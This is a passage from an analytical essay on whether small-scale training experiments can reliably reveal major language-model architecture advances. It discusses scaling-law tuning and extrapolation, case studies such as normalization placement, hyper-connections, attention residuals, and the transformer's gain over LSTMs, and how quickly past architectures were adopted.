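Other choices mattered much less. Researchers have argued for years about which parameters to count, but the team found that six ways of counting all gave a reasonable law. Gradually lowering the learning rate during training cut the prediction error by 98%, but the law was already recognizable without it.

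To explain why larger models are easier to tune, the team estimated how many independent directions in the space of settings really affect the loss near the best combination, and this number, γ, fell towards one as models grew. By its analysis, the error that remains after M random trials shrinks in proportion to

M^(−2/γ)

Quadrupling the number of trials halves the error if γ is 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth if γ is 1. A lab should therefore do most of its searching on small models, where the search is harder but each run takes little compute. It can then use the settings on larger models with small adjustments.

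Such searches take little compute, because training compute rises with the square of model size. The 256 runs that made the law accurate would together use 0.4% of the compute of one billion-parameter run if done at the smallest size, and a quarter of it if done at 34 million parameters. Either amount is negligible for a leading lab, so it can avoid mistaking a badly tuned design for a bad one.

### How far the curves can reach

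Even with accurate tuning, a scaling law can become unreliable far beyond the data used to fit it. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to independent samples, each with 128 runs at four sizes. The laws agreed closely near the data but diverged further out because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. The researchers had predicted losses well about one order of magnitude beyond their data, and they warn against choosing between designs by comparing their curves far beyond that.

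An example shows why this hurts ordinary improvements more than breakthroughs. Suppose the reducible loss is 1 bit at the largest size a lab has tested and is proportional to compute to the power −0.15, as in the earlier example. A modest improvement, with a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.14, lowers it by 2%, or 0.02 bits, while a tenfold gain lowers it by 29%, or 0.29 bits. Suppose also that the lab has misjudged the difference between the two designs' irreducible losses by 0.01 bits.

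| Compute, relative to the largest test | True advantage, gain of 1.14 | True advantage, gain of 10 | Error from the irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0025 | 0.037 | 0.01 |

The true advantages shrink as compute grows, while the error stays the same. At a hundred times the compute, the error is as large as the modest improvement, and the lab could pick the wrong design. At a million times, the error is four times as large as that improvement. The tenfold gain remains larger than the error throughout. Unreliable long extrapolation is therefore a serious obstacle to ranking many small improvements, but a smaller obstacle to recognizing a big one. The example assumes that the gain stays constant, which a lab cannot know about a new design without testing it at more than one size.

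### The normalization case

Lourie and colleagues returned to the placement of normalization layers to show that their method could settle a real question about architecture. The original transformer of 2017 put these layers after each block (post-norm), and training it took delicate tuning. In 2018, two researchers moved them in front of each block (pre-norm). An influential study the next year found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of data. The field didn't agree until 2020, nearly three years after the original transformer, when a theoretical analysis showed that pre-norm gives better-behaved updates at the start of training.

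The team compared the two designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, fitting the laws on the two smaller sizes and checking them on the largest. It trained 128 pre-norm models at each size, and 511, 512 and 128 post-norm models from smallest size to largest. By the same square rule, these runs took about as much compute as training a billion-parameter model 4.6 times, or perhaps 400 chip-hours at the speed of the Tencent runs. Very small models use chips inefficiently, so the real figure is probably higher, but a hundred chips should still finish in a day or two.

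The team then checked whether its search had come close to the best settings for each design. It had, though post-norm needed many more trials. Pre-norm became markedly easier to tune as models grew, while many post-norm runs kept getting stuck at a worse loss. The team also checked whether models with equal loss had equal accuracy on a few easy tasks, and found that all the models followed one trend. Finally, it fitted the scaling laws, and pre-norm was ahead throughout the range of sizes tested. The team concluded that pre-norm was better, as the field had in 2020.

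This is good evidence that results from small models contain the relevant information, but weaker evidence that a lab would have reached the right verdict in 2018, because the team knew the answer before it started. One of the team's two extrapolations, the one with a separate irreducible loss for each design, also favored post-norm. The team had reason to discount that result, because its experiments had already shown that irreducible losses are hard to estimate and because post-norm was harder to tune at every stage. But weighing those reasons takes judgement, and someone who expected post-norm to win could have stressed that extrapolation and asked for more tuning. Even with about four times as many trials at the two smaller sizes, the team thought that post-norm's scaling law could still improve.

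The result is more convincing because post-norm had extra trials, and so a better chance of showing a low loss, but still did worse. Pre-norm's advantage is also largest in deep models, and these models were not deep, so the small scale probably made that advantage harder to detect. A lab choosing a design for its next model would have seen that pre-norm was ahead at all three sizes and much easier to train, so the decision would have been fairly simple even with the long-range forecast in doubt.

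A stronger test would compare a team's written verdicts on several new designs, based on small models, with full-scale results the team had not seen when it wrote them. A leading lab could run this test on its own past decisions, but none has published one for language-model architectures.

### When loss and ability come apart

The method measures only loss, so it assumes that equal loss means equal ability. If so, a design that reaches every level of loss with less compute should also reach every ability with less compute. There is also a practical reason to rely on loss, which changes much more smoothly with scale than task performance does. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale.

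Zhao and colleagues saw large accuracy drops in designs with only 2–3% more loss. Those designs changed attention, whereas the two normalization designs use the same attention, so the normalization case would not have exposed this problem. A breakthrough may well involve a new way of relating tokens to each other, and the assumption is least safe for such a design.

The team plotted accuracy against loss for both designs to check whether they followed the same line. A lab can repeat this check at every model size with little extra compute, but it works only with tasks that a small model can partly do. The team used easy ones, such as grade-school science questions. A weakness in long chains of reasoning would not show up until the models were large enough to attempt them. This is one more reason to test at larger sizes, and it makes the time estimates above somewhat optimistic for unusual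 designs.

### Predicting full-scale results from past ones

Big companies have another advantage over outside researchers: a record of past full-size experiments, which lets them measure how often their small tests were right. *Predictable Scaling* (Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for recommendation models, which predict what a user will click on or buy.

Engineers at Meta constantly propose changes to these models' architecture, input features or data. Testing a change properly takes a full training run. The team instead trains reduced versions of the current and changed models, with less data, smaller tables, or narrower or fewer layers, and measures the relative difference between them. To choose how to shrink the models, it tries many combinations of these reductions on past changes whose full-scale effects it knows, and keeps the combination that would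 have best predicted those effects.

The team tested this on two models, and the reduced versions needed 88% less compute for the smaller model and 79% less for the larger. On the smaller model, the method predicted the effects of 14 changes with an average error below the noise floor. Six of the changes had true effects larger than the noise, and the method ranked all six correctly, which would happen by chance once in 720 attempts. With the best prediction method, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects across all 14 changes was about 0.8.

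The larger model's results were harder to predict. Taking the reduced version's result at face value gave errors of about twice the noise floor for click predictions. The team brought the errors below the noise floor by using earlier curves to extend each training curve, and the rank correlation over seven changes was then 0.71. On a still larger model, shrinking all the layers together left a gap to the full-scale result 38% smaller than shrinking only the parts that store information about users and items.

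The perfect ranking would be less useful in practice than it sounds, because the team could identify the six important changes only from their full-scale results. An engineer with 14 untested changes would not know which six to trust. The tests were also not very small, since savings of 79–88% mean that a reduced run still used 12–21% of the resources of a full one. For a language model, that would correspond to one of the top rungs of the ladder, far above the models of a few million parameters that Lourie and colleagues used.

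The use of a company's own record should carry over to language models. A lab that has taken dozens of changes to full scale can find out which small tests predicted the outcome, drop the ones that didn't, and quantify its remaining uncertainty. Outsiders who see only published gains cannot do this. The record is least useful for a radically new design, because its past cases all concern more familiar ones. Wesanekar and colleagues make the same point, and recommend combining the small tests with some full-scale runs for newer architectures.

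### A cheap repair for comparisons of data

Sometimes a small change in procedure makes small tests much more reliable. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found one for choosing training data. They compared 23 data recipes using models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The recipes differed in their text sources and in how strictly they removed poor or repeated passages. For each recipe, the researchers tuned the large model separately, as a lab would. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

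At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. One recipe beat a more strictly filtered version of itself at one learning rate and lost to it at a slightly higher one. When the team lowered the small models' learning rate to between a tenth and a hundredth of the usual value, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three families of small models.

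The explanation starts from a single training step. If the step has size η, the loss on a validation text changes by approximately

−η (g_val · g) + ½ η² gᵀHg

Here g is the gradient on the training data, which gives the direction of steepest increase in loss, g_val is the gradient on the validation text, and H describes the curvature of the loss. The first term measures how far training on this data moves the model in the direction that lowers validation loss. The second term depends on curvature and varies with the settings and the model. When η is tiny, the first term dominates and the ranking of recipes reflects how useful the data is, but at a normal η the second term can overturn that ranking.

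This trick probably does not work for architectures. It is designed to find which training text works best for one fixed network. With two different networks, a tiny learning rate would mostly show which one learns faster at first, and there is no clear reason why that should match how they end up. It would also hide instability at normal learning rates, which is one of the main things a lab needs to know about a new architecture. Wang and colleagues did not test either point.

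The more general lesson does apply to architecture tests. In their experiments, much of the apparent failure of small models to predict large ones came from giving every candidate the same settings for fairness. The big retests of transformer designs also used the same settings for every candidate. Lourie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about tuning using a different method, so part of the poor record of small architecture tests probably comes from how researchers run them.

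### Why some larger tests remain necessary

Even careful small-scale experiments cannot remove the need for larger runs. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of a training method as a causal question about how much a change would improve the model the developer wants to build. Researchers can run controlled experiments on small models and repeat them until chance hardly matters, which makes the results reliable for small models. But experiments on small models alone cannot show whether those results hold for large ones. Calling a result a "scaling law" usually means claiming that it does hold for large models.

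Small-scale tests have a mixed record of predicting how larger models will perform. The Chinese lab DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. In other cases, scaling laws stopped holding when researchers changed the mix of training data. Some abilities appear only above a certain size, so researchers can't study them in smaller models.

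How quickly a lab recognizes an advance depends on how soon it is willing to pay for larger tests. It never reaches complete certainty before the main run. A test with a hundredth of the final compute still leaves a hundredfold increase in compute untested, so at some point the lab has to take a risk.

### When the larger test is worth its price

Whether a lab runs a larger test should depend mainly on how big the gain looks. Suppose the test uses 1% of the compute planned for a full-scale run. If the design has a compute-equivalent gain of ten, the lab could train its planned model with a tenth of the compute, saving 90%. The test then saves compute on average if the chance that the gain is real exceeds about 1.1%. If the design offers a gain of only 1.05, the saving is about 5%, and the chance that the gain is real has to exceed 21%.

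In the earlier illustration, a design that passed one small test had a 7% chance of being a real improvement. That chance would be enough to justify an expensive test if the possible gain were tenfold, but a design with a possible gain of 5% would have to pass more small tests first. Labs that behave this way would investigate an apparent breakthrough quickly even if they were slow to adopt ordinary improvements. Their caution about the many small gains in the literature would be a poor guide to how they would treat a very large one.

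The calculation leaves out engineers' time, and giving hundreds of designs a 1% test would use as much compute as several full-scale runs. But apparent tenfold gains should be rare enough that neither problem matters much, and most will turn out to be bugs or unfair comparisons, which a second team can often find in days.

Labs also seem to have more compute to spare for such tests than they used to. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* points out that data-centre construction continued while the growth of training runs slowed, which left more compute available relative to the size of a run. More compute speeds up research, though less than proportionally. Douglas guessed in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that ten times as much would make Google's Gemini programme perhaps five times as fast.

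A design that shows a large gain in small models could plausibly win a leading lab's confidence within two or three months, if it doesn't need lengthy engineering work, and enter a main training run some months later. This estimate depends on the gain appearing in the smallest models tested, because a lab has no reason to run a larger test of a design that looks no better than the old one.

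## The case that a real advance could fail its small tests

The argument that small tests could miss a real advance depends on designs whose advantage grows with compute. In a small model, such a design may look no better than the old one, or clearly worse. Careful tuning and repeated runs would not help, because the disappointing result would be correct for small models.

The mathematics easily allows a real advance to fail its small tests. Convincing examples among language-model architectures are harder to find, and two recent designs that look like examples probably are not.

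### How a gain can grow with compute

Suppose the old design's reducible loss is A·C⁻ᵃ and the new design's is B·C⁻ᵇ, where C is training compute. If b is larger than a, the new design's loss falls faster as compute grows.

To find the compute-equivalent gain, take the loss that the old design reaches with compute C. The new design reaches the same loss with some other amount of compute, C′, so

A·C⁻ᵃ = B·C′⁻ᵇ

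Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives

gain = C/C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

When the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. When b is larger, the gain rises with compute for as long as both formulas hold. The factor in front of C then determines how much compute it takes for the gain to pass 1, and with less compute than that, the new design is worse than the old one.

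Suppose that a/b is 0.75, so the gain grows as the fourth root of compute, and that the new design is half as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Compute used by the old design (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain of the new design |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.16 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.28 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.5 |
| 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| 10²³ | 5 |
| 10²⁶ | 28 |

The break-even point is almost exactly the compute used in one of the Tencent team's 1.2-billion-parameter runs. In that retest, this design would have tied with the baseline and been classed as a change that makes no difference.

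The last row means that the new design could match an old-design model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using a twenty-eighth of the compute. If a lab spent the full 10²⁶ FLOP on the new design, the old design would need about 85 times as much compute to match the result, because the gain keeps growing with compute.

### What the lab would see in its small tests

A lab that ran only one small test would reject this design, but running several at different sizes would give it reason to doubt that result. The gain triples between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a straight line through the results on a logarithmic scale would correctly predict the crossover.

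Chance variation between runs would hardly hide the trend. If b is 0.15, as in the earlier examples, the ratio of the two designs' reducible losses changes by about 8% with each tenfold increase in compute. At a reducible loss of 1, that is a change of 0.08, about sixteen times the standard deviation that Narang and colleagues measured across repeated runs.

A narrowing gap in loss is not a sign of a crossover, though, because two designs with the same irreducible loss get closer in loss as they grow, even if one stays half as efficient as the other at every scale. A rising compute-equivalent gain is a better sign, and the lab can measure it within the range it has tested without estimating the irreducible loss.

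Poor tuning is a bigger problem, because it can produce the same pattern. Small models are more sensitive to their hyperparameters, so badly chosen settings would hurt a new design most at the smallest sizes. The design would then catch up as the models grew, even if its true gain never changed. Testing every such design at larger sizes will use a lot of compute on designs that only match the old one, but labs that test none of them will miss the rare design that overtakes it.

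Researchers have found that the best-performing architecture can change with model size. In the comparison that Tay and colleagues first circulated in 2022, the plain transformer scaled best, but a lab that kept only the winner at one size could have dropped it. This is only weak evidence that small tests could hide a breakthrough, since the transformer was already the standard design and already performed well in small models.

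### The transformer and the LSTM

The best-measured case of a growing gain is the transformer's advantage over the long short-term memory network (LSTM), previously the leading kind of language model. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory.

Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT, measured this advantage while trying to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first removed improvements one at a time from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Each had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and together they fell far short of 22,000. The SwiGLU activation function improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding token positions by 1.44, and moving the normalization layers in front of each block by 1.87.

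The team then compared whole designs at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for transformers and 1.6 million to 20.5 million for LSTMs, tuning the learning rate separately for each family. The reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer, so a/b was 0.72. By the formula above, the transformer's gain grows as C to the power 0.28 and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

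In the version of the paper updated in November 2026, the gain was 7.9 at an easy target (a reducible loss of 3.4) and 29 at a harder one (a reducible loss of 2.5). At 2017 compute levels, it was about 77.

Only the first figure lies safely within the tested range. By the published fit, an LSTM would need roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the harder target. By the standard rule, the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so even the figure of 29 seems to be a short extrapolation. The figure of 77 applies at more than a hundred times the compute of any run in the experiment.

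Further extrapolation is very sensitive to the exponents. The team estimates that all the improvements it considered, including some from other research, together give a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute levels. If the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curve still matching the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Better-tuned LSTMs could also change the slope, and the researchers found little published work on how to scale LSTMs.

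The effects of other changes depended little on scale. A transformer with four features reverted to roughly their 2017 form had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. The choice between two common optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into parameter updates, also made little difference to the exponent.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a transformative design may look modest in small tests. They also raise the possibility of designs that do worse at small scale and better at large scale. But the transformer already did better at small scale, where it was almost eight times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching the easier target. Changes made since 2017 account for a factor of only about 1.3, so an early transformer would still have been about six times as efficient. The two fitted curves, if extended to smaller scales, cross near 5 × 10¹² FLOP, which is too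 small for a useful test because one modern AI chip can perform that much computation in less than a second. A lab that ran this comparison would have badly underestimated the transformer's eventual gain, but it would have had good reason to run a larger test.

Even the advantage over LSTMs measured at small scale may be an underestimate. The models trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, about a paragraph, and an LSTM's fixed memory handicaps it least on short texts. Small-scale tests usually use short texts and few layers as well as few parameters, and each of these limits can hide a different advantage of a new architecture.

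This history provides little evidence about how common hidden advances are, because if every lab dropped a design after a small test, nobody would have a large-scale result to compare with it. The slopes provide somewhat more. Of the architecture changes the MIT team tested, only the move from LSTMs to transformers altered the exponent much. To be missed, a breakthrough would need both a substantially better exponent and poor performance at small scale, a combination that should be rarer than either alone.

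### A better training rule that small tests would have hidden

The same study contains a clearer example of a hidden gain, though it concerns how labs divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, with parameters growing as compute to the power 0.73 and training tokens as compute to the power 0.27. In 2022, Google DeepMind researchers found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Their rule is called Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained with it.

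Gundlach and colleagues took the later loss formula as correct and derived the compute-equivalent gain from switching rules. Their expression gives these values:

| Compute (FLOP) | Gain from the newer rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 10²³ | 7 |

Near 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules give almost the same split, so a test there could not have distinguished them. Extrapolating the trend would have been even more misleading. A lab that measured the gain at the three smallest budgets would have seen it shrink towards zero and might reasonably have stopped. A gain that falls at first can rise later, which is a serious objection to relying on slopes from a few small sizes.

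These values come from a formula, and the team had no record of which rule each developer followed, so the values do not establish how much compute labs wasted. Changing the split between parameters and data also requires no new code, which makes a large test much easier to arrange than for a new architecture. Still, the example is realistic because a well-funded lab fitted its recommendation to small runs, and the better rule was valuable mainly in larger ones.

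### Hyper-connections

Two designs in the Tencent retest look at first like advances that failed because the models were too small. Both change the residual stream, the running sum that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds its output to.

Hyper-connections, which Defa Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, replace this single stream with several parallel ones. The model learns how to mix the streams, which combination of them each layer reads, and how to write the layer's output back. In the retest by Zhao and colleagues, the design scored 9.8 standard deviations below the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, and its training broke down at 3 billion. The team considered the result consistent with a benefit that appears only in larger models.

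The Chinese lab DeepSeek had better results. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained models with 27 billion parameters and found that the original hyper-connections improved performance but made training unstable, with a sudden rise in the loss around step 12,000. The mixing matrices of successive layers multiply together, and in the 27-billion-parameter model their combined effect amplified some signals up to 3,000 times.

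To limit the amplification, DeepSeek restricted each mixing matrix to non-negative entries, with every row and column summing to one. Mixing then averages the streams, so it cannot amplify them overall. Multiplying such matrices together preserves this property, so the restriction works for any number of layers. DeepSeek's software enforces the restriction only approximately, but the largest amplification fell from a factor of about 3,000 to about 1.6. The restricted version added 6.7% to training time.

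The ordinary 27-billion-parameter model averaged 53.1 across eight benchmarks, compared with 56.7 for the model with the original hyper-connections and 57.6 for the one with the restricted version. DeepSeek also compared the restricted version with the ordinary model at 3 and 9 billion parameters. The gain was already present at 3 billion, and the relative improvement in loss shrank slightly as the models grew.

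*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) confirms that the V4 models use the restricted version. Xie and colleagues list the earlier DeepSeek-V3 among the models with ordinary residual connections, so the Tencent team appears to be mistaken in writing that it used hyper-connections too.

The retest probably failed because it used a much simpler design. Zhao and colleagues explain in an appendix that their shared code did not give the module access to each layer's input. They therefore built a version with two streams, one of them a slowly changing average of past outputs, and left out the learned mixing. DeepSeek's experiments suggest that the learned mixing is the most important part. Turning it on alone lowered the loss by 0.022, compared with 0.027 for the complete design. The Tencent result is therefore weak evidence about hyper-connections at any size.

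DeepSeek's experience suggests that large-scale tests can produce false negatives as well as small ones, especially if a lab rejects a design as soon as a run fails. The original design worked well enough in smaller models to attract interest, then became unstable in a large one. A lab that rejected it at that point would have lost the gain. DeepSeek kept the gain by finding the cause of the instability and changing one part of the design.

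### Attention residuals

Attention residuals (AttnRes) did even worse in the retest. At 1.2 billion parameters, they scored 29.5 standard deviations below the baseline, and their loss was 13% higher. The deficit in accuracy was slightly larger at 3 billion parameters.

The design replaces the plain running sum with a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs. Each layer has a learned vector, which is compared with those outputs to set their weights. The most practical version saves memory by grouping the layers into blocks, often about eight in total, and weighting whole blocks instead of individual layers.

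The design comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. The Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026) compares it with ordinary residual connections at five small model sizes. The paper also tests a lighter version of DeepSeek's restricted hyper-connections. Three of the five sizes appear here, with compute estimated from active parameters by the standard rule.

| Active parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, ordinary | Loss, restricted hyper-connections | Loss, attention residuals |
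|---|---|---|---|---|
| 194 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.931 | 1.906 | 1.899 |
| 296 million | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.829 | 1.807 | 1.804 |
| 528 million | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.719 | 1.694 | 1.692 |

These results largely rule out model size as the explanation for the Tencent failure. Both designs beat the baseline with about a quarter of the compute of a 1.2-billion-parameter Tencent run, and also with twice that run's compute. The gain did not grow noticeably with compute, since the fitted exponents for the baseline and the two versions of attention residuals were all 0.057 or 0.058. The block version's compute-equivalent gain was 1.25.

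An unsuitable recipe is a more plausible explanation. Attention residuals won in Moonshot's tests with hyperparameters chosen for the baseline, so the design doesn't generally need special tuning. But it may suit one lab's setup better than the other's. Moonshot's baseline was a mixture-of-experts model, with much higher learning rates than Tencent's and several times as many training tokens per active parameter. Tencent's was dense, meaning it used all its parameters for every token.

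The two teams' versions also differ in the starting values of the learned vectors. According to Moonshot's paper, these must be zero so that every layer initially averages the earlier outputs equally. Zhao and colleagues used small random values. This difference alone probably mattered little, because the initial weights were still almost equal under their formula.

Another difference in the formulas may have mattered more. The Tencent version divides each comparison score by the square root of the model's width, about 45, and Moonshot's version does not. A learned vector in the Tencent version must therefore become about 45 times as long to have the same effect. The layers may have spent much of their training averaging all earlier outputs almost equally, which would waste much of the design's flexibility. The Tencent team says it checked its code line by line against the original, so this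 explanation remains a conjecture until someone reruns the test with the original formula.

Moonshot also tested the design in a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The model matched or beat the baseline on all 15 benchmarks. The largest improvement was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the score rose from 36.9 to 44.4. This experiment was separate from the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear model that Moonshot released. Raschka explains in an article also called *Attention Residuals* that the released model uses ordinary residual connections.

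Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, is Moonshot's first very large model with the design. Kimi (2026) credits all the changes since the previous generation, including new training data and methods, with improving scaling efficiency about 2.5 times. Attention residuals probably contributed a small part of that. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot's technical report describes a small but consistent improvement for about 4% more training cost. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model in which another developer used the block version, which makes an error specific to Moonshot's code less likely.

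Both cases are better examples of results failing to transfer across setups than across scales. They still matter for the missed-advance view, because a lab that rejected either design after a test like Tencent's would have made a mistake. That mistake would have done fairly little harm, since a gain of 1.25 is far too small to cause a capability jump. But an outside idea with a much larger gain could fail for the same reason if the first team to rebuild it left out an essential part. Asking the inventors to check the code, as Narang and colleagues did, might reveal the omission.

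### Limits that appear only in large models

A power law describes a gain that grows smoothly, but some designs are valuable because they prevent a particular failure in large models. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in August 2026 that the main purpose of architecture research is to remove whatever prevents a model from making good use of more compute, and that a lower loss at a fixed size is often a side effect.

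His classic example is the transformer. Earlier language models had to pass information forwards through a fixed-size memory and pass training signals backwards through every step of the text, and those signals faded over long distances. Attention gave the transformer direct access to earlier tokens, and residual connections let signals travel through many layers, so researchers could usefully train on longer texts and build deeper networks.

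Query-key normalization (the QK-Norm of the Tencent study) is a less obvious example. Attention compares a "query" vector for the current token with a "key" vector for each token it can see, then uses an exponential function to turn the resulting scores into weights. A difference of 10 between two scores makes one weight about 22,000 times the other. A model therefore learns to focus sharply on one token by lengthening its vectors, which spreads the scores further apart. In a large model each score also sums more terms, so extreme scores become more likely. Eventually nearly all the weight can fall on one token, and the arithmetic can exceed the chips' limited precision. The loss then jumps, and training may fail.

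The remedy rescales both vectors to a standard length before comparing them. Millidge says it hardly changes the loss of small models but is vital for stable training at scale. The Tencent results fit part of this account, since the method's small gain in accuracy at 1.2 billion parameters more than doubled at 3 billion. But the unmodified model also trained stably at both sizes, so those runs did not test whether the method prevents instability.

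Millidge concedes in a footnote that he suspects such limits usually begin as small inefficiencies, which are noticeable in small models and worsen with scale. If so, a remedy would usually show some small benefit early on. A lab with sensitive tests could then keep the remedy as a candidate, but would have trouble distinguishing it from the many minor improvements that never become important.

When a large model keeps crashing, engineers have a strong reason to look for the cause and can then test remedies against that failure. They can also try to reproduce it with little compute, for instance by training a small model with many layers, long texts, unusually high learning rates or low numerical precision. A lab that judged candidates only by the final loss of a short run under easy conditions would miss much of this information.

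Removing a limit doesn't necessarily cause a jump in capability. If the limit would have made large runs fail, removing it mainly lets progress continue at its previous rate. A jump is more plausible if the old design has wasted compute for years without obviously failing, so that everyone treats its performance as normal. The fading signals in older language models were roughly that kind of problem, because the models still trained and gave useful results. A similar limit in today's transformers would be hard to recognize, since no lab has a better design to compare them with.

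### When the starting model is too weak

A similar argument on LessWrong concerns reasoning training, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps and is rewarded for a correct final answer. On a weak model, the method would have looked like one small trick among many. Its importance became clear only once models were good enough to benefit from it.

Suppose that two models are trained with the same method, and each makes 16 attempts at every problem. If the stronger model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, it solves 81% of problems at least once. If the weaker model's chance is one in 10,000, it solves only 0.16% of problems at least once. The stronger model therefore gets a useful reward on about 500 times as many problems. A test on the weaker model would show almost no progress and would provide very little evidence about how the method works on the stronger one.

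Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, although such models need much more compute to produce an answer. That gain is large enough to matter to the question of whether progress comes in jumps. The historical claim is harder to assess, because it concerns what researchers would have concluded from experiments on weaker models. The simple calculation also exaggerates the difference, since a developer can give a weak model easier problems or reward partial success.

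Reasoning training also had a practical advantage over a new architecture because a lab could apply it to its strongest existing model without repeating the pre-training. A new architecture usually needs a large model trained from scratch, so its developers have to justify most of the cost before they can see whether it becomes useful at that scale.

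## How long past architectures took to be recognized

If unreliable small tests make labs slow to trust new designs, we would expect labs to have waited a long time for better evidence before adopting the architectures they now use. Four of these architectures have a fairly clear public history: the transformer, mixture-of-experts layers, the vision transformer and the sparse attention that DeepSeek introduced in 2025.

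The intervals in this table run from when a design was first published to when a leading lab first made public a large model that used it, so they overstate how long recognition took.

| Design | Published | Early results | First large model | Interval | Capabilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | Beat the best earlier translation systems | OpenAI's GPT, June 2018 | 12 months | Rose roughly along the trend |
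| Mixture-of-experts | January 2017 | Beat the best earlier language model with 6% of the computation | Google's Switch Transformer, January 2021 | 4 years (about 7 for leading open models) | Rose gradually |
| Vision transformer | October 2020 | Lost on a small dataset, won on a very large one | OpenAI's CLIP, January 2021 | 3 months | Stayed close to the previous best at first |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | February 2025 | Beat full attention on 7 of 9 benchmarks | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | 7 months | Stayed level, at lower cost |

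A long delay supports the gradual view only if doubt about test results caused it. A lab that already believes in a design may still have to wait for faster chips, better software or a way to keep training stable.

### The transformer

Researchers added attention to neural translation systems in 2014, three years before the transformer, so that the network could look back at individual words of the source sentence while it wrote the translation. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported that attention added 5.0 points on the BLEU scale, which rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human ones. These systems still processed text one token at a time.

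*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the token-by-token part and relied on attention alone. The paper compared the result with earlier systems on a standard English-to-German translation test.

| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Convolutional system | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Mixture-of-experts system | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
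| Transformer, small version | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large version | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) reported translation results for a small and a large Transformer. From English to German, the small version beat an older mixture-of-experts system with a sixth of the compute, after 12 hours of training on eight chips. From English to French, it scored 38.1 BLEU, below the 39.9 to 40.6 of three older systems that had used roughly 40 times as much compute. The large version scored 41.8, higher than all three.

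The small tests were therefore right from the start. OpenAI released its first GPT model a year later, and there is no public sign that doubt about the tests delayed it. GPT also required the idea of training a transformer on plain text first and on particular tasks afterwards, which did not come from the translation work. Training remained delicate until researchers settled where to put the normalization layers. The available chips were not an obstacle, because they are well suited to processing all the tokens of a training text at once, as a transformer can.

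Tests on other tasks might have been less clear. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) cites research, including a study of speech models, in which older designs such as the LSTM were more efficient than transformers at small scale. A lab that began with such a test would have had a reason to wait before adopting transformers.

### Whether the transformer was one step or several

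Forecasters disagree about whether the transformer was one large step or several small ones. Those who call it a single step argue that no series of small, useful changes leads from an LSTM to a transformer, because someone has to remove the recurrent part altogether. They expect the next major architecture to come from a line of research that most labs ignore.

Others stress how much of the transformer came from earlier work. Attention came from earlier translation systems, and researchers had already used self-attention, in which the tokens of one text attend to each other, for several tasks. A footnote in the original paper also credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrence with self-attention, and Noam Shazeer with proposing parallel attention operations, scaled attention scores, and a way to represent each token's position.

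Both sides can be right about the design, but a forecast of capabilities depends on performance, which can rise smoothly even when the design changes completely. A new kind of technology often starts out worse than the old one, and people switch once it is slightly better. The transformer was better from its first publication, though not by an extraordinary margin for its time. Among systems that used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the mixture-of-experts system raised the score by 1.4 points in January 2017, and the transformer raised it by another 2.4 in June.

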